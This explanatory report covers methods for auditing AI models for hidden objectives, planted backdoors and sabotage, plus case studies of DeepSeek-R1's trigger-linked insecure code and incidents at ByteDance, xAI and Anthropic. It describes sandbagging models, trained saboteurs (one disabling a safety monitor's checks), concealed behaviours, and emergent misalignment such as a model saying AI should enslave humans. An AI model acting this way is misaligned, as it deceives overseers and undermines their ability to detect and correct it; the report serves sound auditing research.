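The autoencoder was more useful for investigations that started from a strange answer. When the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe, a search for similar documents found only other recipes. But features related to reward-model errors were active while it wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause it to add the chocolate. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious document alone because it connects the document's subject to the behaviour.

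### What the fourth team's failure shows

The team without access to the training data did not find the hidden objective. Anthropic calls data access crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to data, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Differences in skill or in access to the model could also have mattered.

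We can be more confident that the data helped the other three, because they found the answer in it. But the researchers had put a plain-English explanation of the model's behaviour into that data, and a real dataset may not contain one.

Even such documents would not establish intent. An investigator who found a false study in a real dataset might suspect poisoning, but the collectors could have scraped a hoax or a piece of fiction in good faith. Intent can also be uncertain when the cause looks like an accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this led researchers to faulty training examples, apparently from a botched translation job, in which the questions had been translated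 into English but the answers had not.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

Unlike a human auditor, an AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same audit in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to these successes. Anthropic had used this audit to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on other models.

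The researchers built two more agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour they specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it collected.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then varied the agents' access to training data. They also tried a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of the model under investigation. The first turns a record of internal activity, $h$, into a written description $z$. The second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training reduces the average error

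$$\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activity if the second copy can reconstruct it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs without any training data. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The fourth team's task was therefore very hard but not impossible.

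Agents did better with only the early training text, which contained the invented study, than with the data from every stage. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. With only the early text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and the new tool did not help.

These success rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42%, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different agent and different tools. Success also required identifying only the root cause, whereas the human teams had to list all 52 errors.

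The new tool's descriptions can be wrong, and some mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was processing. The researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no similar check for claims about the model's motives. They therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

How well a method works can also depend on how the model learned to conceal its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3. Two unusual ways of prompting had revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the new one.

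### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A method that works on one model may exploit a peculiarity of that model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was hiding messages in the output when the model appeared to be writing training data for other models. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to disclose it in two ways, which gave 56 models.

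An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
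| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. The helper model writes many different openings and collects the results. Without this help, the agent did not try text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

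Some tools made the agent worse by giving it false leads. Encouraging honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped in particular cases. With one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but text completion with a helper succeeded in 15.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against disclosure. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against disclosure, and no tool beat ordinary chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion probably did well on the first group because those models could reproduce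 the documents, much as the sleeper agents leaked their training examples to Microsoft's scanner.

### Making models describe their own training

Another approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a base model, then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. An examiner can attach this adapter to a new model derived from the same base.

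An agent with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's advantage may be very small.

The adapter also had some success with a realistic form of interference. The researchers fine-tuned nine models to comply with encoded harmful requests, using data that looked either harmless or unreadable. A program that condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the missing safeguards in 57.8% of attempts. It did not identify the encoding that triggered this behaviour, so an investigator would have learned that the safeguards were missing but not how to reproduce the failure.

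The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours in the Llama version of Anthropic's audited model, compared with two without it. But the hidden aim behind them, getting high scores from reward models, never appeared in the model's outputs, so an investigator could have mistaken the behaviours for 16 unrelated faults.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried to pass on a hidden behaviour without the training that concealed it. For each of 14 AuditBench models (the teachers), they trained a student to imitate its answers to ordinary questions. When asked directly, the teachers disclosed their behaviour 22% of the time on average, and the students did so 65% of the time at their best stage of training. A language model given three random answers identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of attempts for the students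 and 38% for the teachers.

As a control, the researchers also trained a student on answers from a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this student falsely claimed to have the behaviour at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, an urge to form emotional bonds and a habit of self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%.

As with subliminal learning, the gains were much smaller when the student came from a different base model. Prasanna and colleagues doubt that the method would work on a model that has no usable knowledge of its own behaviour, which may be true of many backdoored models.

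### Audits that include innocent models

Anthropic's original audit used only one model, and the auditors knew it had a problem. They therefore did not have to decide whether a strange answer was evidence of a hidden aim.

The UK AI Security Institute made this decision part of the test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

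After up to 160 hours of work, a second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and one sandbagger, and cleared the other sandbagger. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved benign models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

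*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful audit, held at Anthropic in January 2026. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five models correctly within two hours.

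The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of other conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose that an audit flags a share $d$ of models with a hidden function and a share $f$ of clean ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model has a hidden function change by a factor of

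$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden function and the audit never flags a clean model. If the audit catches 95% of hidden functions, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches 58%, the probability falls only to about 4.5%, and if it catches 22%, to about 8%. If the audit instead flags clean models as often as the others, a clean result leaves the probability at 10%.

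AuditBench's success rates can't directly replace $d$. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to submit ten guesses about each one. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can identify a planted behaviour, but not whether it can tell when a model has none.

The January 2026 audit did include clean models, but it covered only five models in all. It caught all three saboteurs, but that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so a clean result would be weak evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

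Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that resembles honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. It might not look suspicious in any single conversation, so auditors might have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks. The team had not seen its automated agents do this effectively, and a low average could still come from poor training rather than sabotage.

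## DeepSeek-R1's insecure code: planted or a side effect of training?

A fault that shows up only in averages is hard to explain, even when anyone can download the model. In November 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* described such a fault in DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that supposedly learned a jailbreak from GitHub. R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet or other politically sensitive subjects in China, even though these had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about insecure code, but it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write it.

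### What CrowdStrike measured

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They used 121 versions of this opening, all but one of which added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each combination of task and opening five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. They ran the full R1 model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

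A language model scored each response from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 responses. That is accurate enough to compare averages if errors are equally common for every opening, but 85 responses are too few to check this across 121 openings.

When the prompt included no added context, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

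The second opening differs from the first in two ways, because it mentions an industrial control system as well as Tibet. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results in September 2025, including a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group named. Measured against that, Tibet adds only 4.4 points. Each opening had 250 responses, so the standard error of the difference is about

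$$\sqrt{\frac{0.228\times 0.772}{250}+\frac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}}\approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. A gap of 4.4 points could easily arise by chance.

This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's report of statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China). Tibet appeared in several openings, and combining them would give a more precise estimate. But the November post gives a vulnerability rate for only one politically sensitive opening and names no statistical test, so readers can't check the overall pattern.

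CrowdStrike also tested two Western open models, with 70 billion and 120 billion weights, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The added words often affected the smaller model even more than R1. The post gives the rate at which the Western models wrote vulnerable code without the added words, but not how much the added words changed that rate. The missing comparison matters because a Western model might also write worse code for some customers.

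Other results are harder to dismiss as noise. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused, which CrowdStrike calls an "intrinsic kill switch". There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights. But a refusal is a visible form of censorship and doesn't show that R1 secretly weakens code.

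In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a web application for a Uyghur community. One version had working sign-up and administration pages but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open them. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Applications for a football fan club had much less serious flaws. The post doesn't give the number of repetitions.

### Attempts to repeat the result

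In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz compared two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases with a neutral control and found no noticeable difference. The experiment collected 100 responses per phrase, five for each of 20 tasks. If the true rates of vulnerable code were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference.

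A larger test also found no noticeable difference. It used 282 examples from CyberSecEval 4, a public collection of security tests, and graded the code with a program that looks for known flaws rather than with a language model. R1 also did no worse on ordinary programming problems when the prompt was openly hostile to the Chinese government.

These results make a large, general effect less likely, but the replication had problems. In one experiment, about 85% of the code was vulnerable even without trigger phrases, which left little room for that rate to rise. A commenter who read the responses agreed that the code was that insecure. gersonkroiz also warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that the replicators had no background in security.

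Two companies found related effects in other Chinese models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with the same kind of prompt opening as CrowdStrike used. When the customer was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Scores rose by 5% and 20% for two other Chinese models, did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

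Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, mainly because of refusals. Those scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over many phrases and tasks, and the published results include no margins of error. The 130% figure is large enough to take seriously, but the 5% rise could well be noise. The firm also says the Chinese models refused every request directed against China while accepting the matching request about Russia, but the highest average refusal rate in its own chart is 80%.

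Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional but recommends banning Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. A buyer can reasonably reject an unreliable model without evidence of sabotage, but the model's overall rate of insecure code matters more to that decision than the cause of the flaws.

The security company Hirundo ran a more controlled test, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). Its researchers repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build the same web service, changing only the customer. They then attacked the finished applications with ready-made exploits instead of relying on a language model to judge the code. The test included 190 applications for each of the main customers.

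According to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But Hirundo chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small trial, so the result is weak evidence about programming in general. Anoni.net had found no third-party replication as of 1 November 2026.

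In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than agents built on American models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims. Neither finding shows whether the models write less secure code for some customers than for others.

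### How training can have such a side effect

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure answers that did not mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

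On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

In two control experiments, the models stayed well behaved. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehavior. The model seems to have learned something from examples of giving such code to people who hadn't asked for it.

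In another variant, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained the sleeper agents' DEPLOYMENT trigger. The finished model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The researchers had deliberately planted the insecure code, but nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving humans in response to the trigger, so a behaviour can depend on a trigger even if nobody intended that behaviour.

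OpenAI researchers later looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after such training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One particularly influential feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that training on bad medical advice can have a similar effect to training on insecure code, with models giving misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect occurred even in models with half a billion weights.

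CrowdStrike suggests that something similar happened to R1. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the government's line. R1 might then have learned to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something bad, and started to behave badly in general when a prompt mentioned them.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Betley and colleagues started with insecure code and got misaligned opinions, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation runs in the other direction, from political training to insecure code. Censored answers about Tibet are also quite different from secretly flawed programs. A simpler possibility is that R1 learned to refuse requests from certain groups, and that this training sometimes makes it answer them carelessly instead. In that case, code should be least secure for the groups that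 R1 refuses most often, which CrowdStrike could check with its existing data.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

R1's insecure code has three main possible explanations. Someone may have planted a backdoor that makes R1 write less secure code for chosen groups, the insecure code may be an unintended side effect of political training, or R1 may be sensitive to irrelevant words in a prompt, whether or not they are political. The table shows what an investigator should expect in each case.

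| Test | Planted backdoor | Side effect of political training | Ordinary sensitivity to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Tibet or Falun Gong with similar places or groups that China does not censor | The gap mostly disappears | The gap mostly disappears | Some replacements cause equally large gaps |
| Run the same prompts on earlier versions of the model | The gap appears after the stage where someone planted it | The gap grows along with censorship | Earlier versions and Western models have similar gaps |
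| Weaken the model's political alignment | The gap may remain | The gap shrinks | The gap changes little |
| Examine the flaws | The code works but has flaws an attacker can use | The flaws vary, and some code doesn't run | The flaws resemble those in other code by the model |
| Search the training data | Sensitive terms appear with insecure code | There are censored answers but few such pairs | Neither is necessary |

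The easiest test is to replace the political terms with matched neutral ones, which would show whether politics matters at all. There is good reason to suspect ordinary sensitivity to wording. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how tiny random changes to a prompt affect the security of generated code, and its test models include older DeepSeek and Qwen coding models and Meta's CodeLlama. An investigator would need many replacement terms, because a single pair of places could differ by chance. The investigator would also need about 1,500 responses for each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.4 points, like the one between the two control-system openings.

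CrowdStrike's list includes the terrorist group Islamic State, which is a useful control because it is condemned far beyond China. According to the Washington Post, 42.1% of R1's code for an industrial control system run by Islamic State was unsafe, a much higher rate than for Tibet. R1 may therefore write worse code for any group it associates with something bad. Testing Western models would help show whether they do the same.

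Even a clear result with neutral terms wouldn't distinguish a planted backdoor from a side effect of political training, since both could produce a gap only for sensitive subjects. Finding that the gap extends to subjects nobody would have chosen as triggers wouldn't distinguish them either, because Hughes and colleagues found that a planted backdoor can also react to related names.

Comparing versions could narrow down when the gap arose. DeepSeek has also published DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it built R1 from, and R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base without the later stages that shaped R1's answers. If the gap exists in R1 but not in these two, the later stages probably introduced it. *R1dacted* (2025) made a similar comparison for censorship. It tested DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and V3 censored them much less often. If political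 training causes the coding gap, V3 should have a smaller gap than R1.

The smaller model trained on R1's answers began as a Llama model from Meta, so its larger effects may have come from those answers. But a model trained only on answers to ordinary requests is less likely to pick up a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. The effects are therefore slight evidence against a narrow planted backdoor, unless DeepSeek's training prompts included the sensitive terms or Llama already had the same weakness.

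Hirundo tried to weaken Qwen3-Coder's political alignment by retraining it to forget pro-government answers, then repeated the web-service test. The three gaps it had found in the original model were no longer statistically significant. Luria describes this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but that was already almost certain because Hirundo ran the model itself. Whether political training caused the vulnerability is a more interesting question.

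The experiment provides some evidence that it did, but any retraining could disturb a fragile gap of 11 percentage points. To test for this, Hirundo would need to compare the result with a model retrained to forget something unrelated. The retrained model's applications for a US defence contractor also still differed significantly in security from those for a neutral customer. According to anoni.net, Hirundo interpreted this as an effect of the type of organisation and not the country, as one would expect from ordinary sensitivity to prompts. The company acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose.

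A similar test is possible for R1, because the American company Perplexity published a version in 2025 that it had retrained to remove political censorship. Investigators could also change the model's internal activity directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature associated with alignment to the Chinese government in models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and tests its effect on answers to 30 political questions. Investigators could suppress that feature while the model writes code for a customer in Tibet. If the code became as secure as code for other customers, that would be good evidence that the insecure code is a side effect of political training.

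The flaws seem to be evidence against sabotage. In CrowdStrike's first example, R1 put passwords and other secrets directly into a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, and the program wasn't even valid PHP code. A saboteur would want the program to run so that the customer would use it. The effect is also weak for a backdoor, and closer to what one might expect from a natural vulnerability. Even if a planted trigger caused the entire rise from 19% to 27.2%, it would make only about one in ten otherwise secure answers insecure. An attacker might accept this to avoid detection, but most planted triggers in experiments work far more reliably.

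Only the training data could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about the cause, and DeepSeek has not published it. If the data contained thousands of requests from Tibetan customers paired with insecure code, a side effect would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, the examples might have come from a careless source rather than been planted deliberately.

On the published evidence, a deliberate backdoor is the least likely of the three explanations. Choosing between the other two is harder, and both may be partly true. R1's refusals show that politics affects its behaviour, but nobody has shown that politics explains most of the variation in its code.

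### What two House chairs concluded about Chinese models

A year after CrowdStrike's post, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China argue that a company that adopts a model also imports the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". One of the report's five findings is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

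This finding doesn't depend on any of the three explanations for R1's code. An ordinary test would probably miss an 8-point gap that appears only for customers in Tibet, whether someone planted it or not. Evidence of such a gap would support the committees' warning, but it wouldn't show that the Chinese government or DeepSeek intended the gap.

The report has more direct evidence of how widely companies use the models. The committees began the investigation in April 2026 and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. These figures show dependence,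 which would make a hidden fault more harmful, but they aren't evidence of a fault. The committees also drew on classified briefings, which outside readers can't assess.

Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that hosting models there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But US hosting doesn't reduce the risk of insecure code, because any flaw is in the program that the model writes.

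Chinese critics have mostly questioned the motives behind such measures. When the committees asked DoorDash for information in August 2026, experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China also objected in October when the US government told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The inquiry may well be political, but that isn't evidence about whether R1 writes weaker code for some customers.

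Smalley (2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include systematic tests of Chinese models, which would be much more informative if testers gave American models the same prompts, because a gap that appears in both could hardly be a Chinese backdoor. The chairs also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. A company could use it to check whether its software contains R1, which can be difficult to find out once someone has adapted and renamed the model. But to learn why R1 writes insecure code, investigators would need records of how DeepSeek trained it.

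## Sabotage, unauthorised change or bug: incidents at ByteDance, xAI and Anthropic

Researchers outside DeepSeek couldn't determine why R1 writes insecure code, partly because they had no training records. A company investigating its own system has far more evidence, but finding a cause can still take weeks. It took weeks at ByteDance in 2024, where the company accused an intern of sabotaging training runs, and at Anthropic in 2025, when bugs made Claude worse and some users suspected deliberate degradation. xAI needed less than two days in May 2025 to explain why its chatbot Grok kept raising an unrelated political subject.

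### Possible causes, and who can check them

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a procedure for such investigations. Investigators first collect evidence, starting with whatever disappears fastest. The contents of a processor's memory may be gone by the next request, while training data can last for years. Investigators then preserve the evidence by hashing it and recording who handled it. Finally, they analyse it and report what they found and how sure they are.

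For the analysis, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list these possible causes:

- data poisoning
- a backdoor
- prompt injection
- corruption of the documents that a system looks up
- a jailbreak
- drift, a change in the model's behaviour over time
- a compromised supplier or a swapped model
- harmful behaviour without any attack, from a model that works as it should

The last item is the null hypothesis, and it keeps investigators from assuming that every incident has a culprit. But the list has no separate entries for a defective chip, a bug in the software that runs the model, or an employee who edits a prompt without permission. An investigator would need all three entries to classify the incidents below.

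The causes an investigator can rule out depend on how much of the system they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place grey-box access between white-box and black-box access. It covers logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights or training data. A company that deploys someone else's model usually has grey-box access.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples and report this with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant can show that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant behaves badly but not why, and by then the provider has updated the model. The people affected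 first by an incident are therefore often the least able to explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure a first scaffold because nobody has yet evaluated it on a range of real investigations.

### The intern at ByteDance

In the summer of 2024, model training in ByteDance's commercial technology team became unstable and gave disappointing results. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that the company's machine-learning specialists could not find the cause (cited in Wu, 2024, *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*).

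Engineers in this position have many innocent explanations to consider. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 processors. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 8,000 would have about 30 failures a week. Someone who secretly stopped one job a day would raise this to 37. If failures are independent, the weekly count typically varies by about $\sqrt{30}\approx 5.5$, so a week with 37 would look ordinary. Over two months the engineers would see about 320 failures instead of 260, an increase that chance alone would hardly ever produce, but they would notice it only if they knew the normal rate.

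ByteDance concluded that a doctoral student on an internship was responsible. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It dismissed him in August.

The public heard about the attack only in October, when users of the Chinese network WeChat claimed that it had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with training, but the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company denied losses of more than 10 million dollars. ByteDance also said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

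In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a lawsuit of this size against an intern is unusual in China. If one processor costs two dollars an hour, the damages would pay for less than three days on 8,000 processors, whereas two months would cost about 23 million dollars. The rumour is therefore plausible only if the sabotage wasted nearly all the work of a very large cluster for weeks. But a company needn't sue for everything it lost, so the size of the claim doesn't establish the true loss.

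ByteDance has not published its evidence against the intern. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, ByteDance accused the intern in an internal notice of tampering with code, and he repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

The most detailed allegations come from an anonymous letter by people who say they worked with him, translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. They claim that the attacks lasted at least two months and affected nearly 30 employees. They also claim that he attended the meetings where colleagues discussed the failures, and changed his methods in response. If true, that would be strong evidence of intent, because a defective chip or an ordinary bug doesn't change when engineers discuss a new theory about it. But the letter is unsigned, and a court would have to examine the records and the recording its writers mention.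 A court in Beijing accepted the case, but no verdict seems to have become public.

ByteDance's engineers presumably had white-box access to everything they were training, but that wasn't enough, because they would also have needed to know who had changed the shared code and when. Outsiders can't even query the damaged models, so they can report only what each side says.

### The change to Grok's prompt

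For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok brought up the same subject, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

Poisoned training data, manipulated search results, a new version of the model or a changed prompt could each have made one subject appear in so many answers. The sudden start made a gradual cause less likely. The most obvious explanation was a changed prompt, but users could not check this because they could not see the prompt.

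Some people asked Grok to explain its behaviour. According to SpaceDaily, it told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. In an answer to CNBC, quoted by eWeek, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. The first answer was closer to xAI's later account, but users had no way of knowing which to believe. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any information about the cause.

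xAI published its explanation the following night. According to the statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI had reversed it.

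This is good evidence of a deliberate act. A bug might make Grok repeat itself, but it is very unlikely to write an instruction about South African politics. Whether the act was unauthorised is less certain, because xAI is the only source for that claim. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also gave no motive. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide of white people, but this doesn't show who edited the prompt or on whose behalf.

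xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company did not say whether the May change also caused an answer in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. It promised round-the-clock monitoring and stricter reviews, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can compare later versions with these, but they depend on xAI to publish the prompt that Grok actually uses.

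### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

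A low error rate can reach many people because each of them sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have a chance of

$$1-0.992^{45}\approx 30\%$$

of meeting the fault at least once. In reality the errors came in clusters, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. One person could therefore have a terrible afternoon while a colleague with the same model noticed nothing.

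The second bug was a faulty server setting. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word could appear in an English answer.

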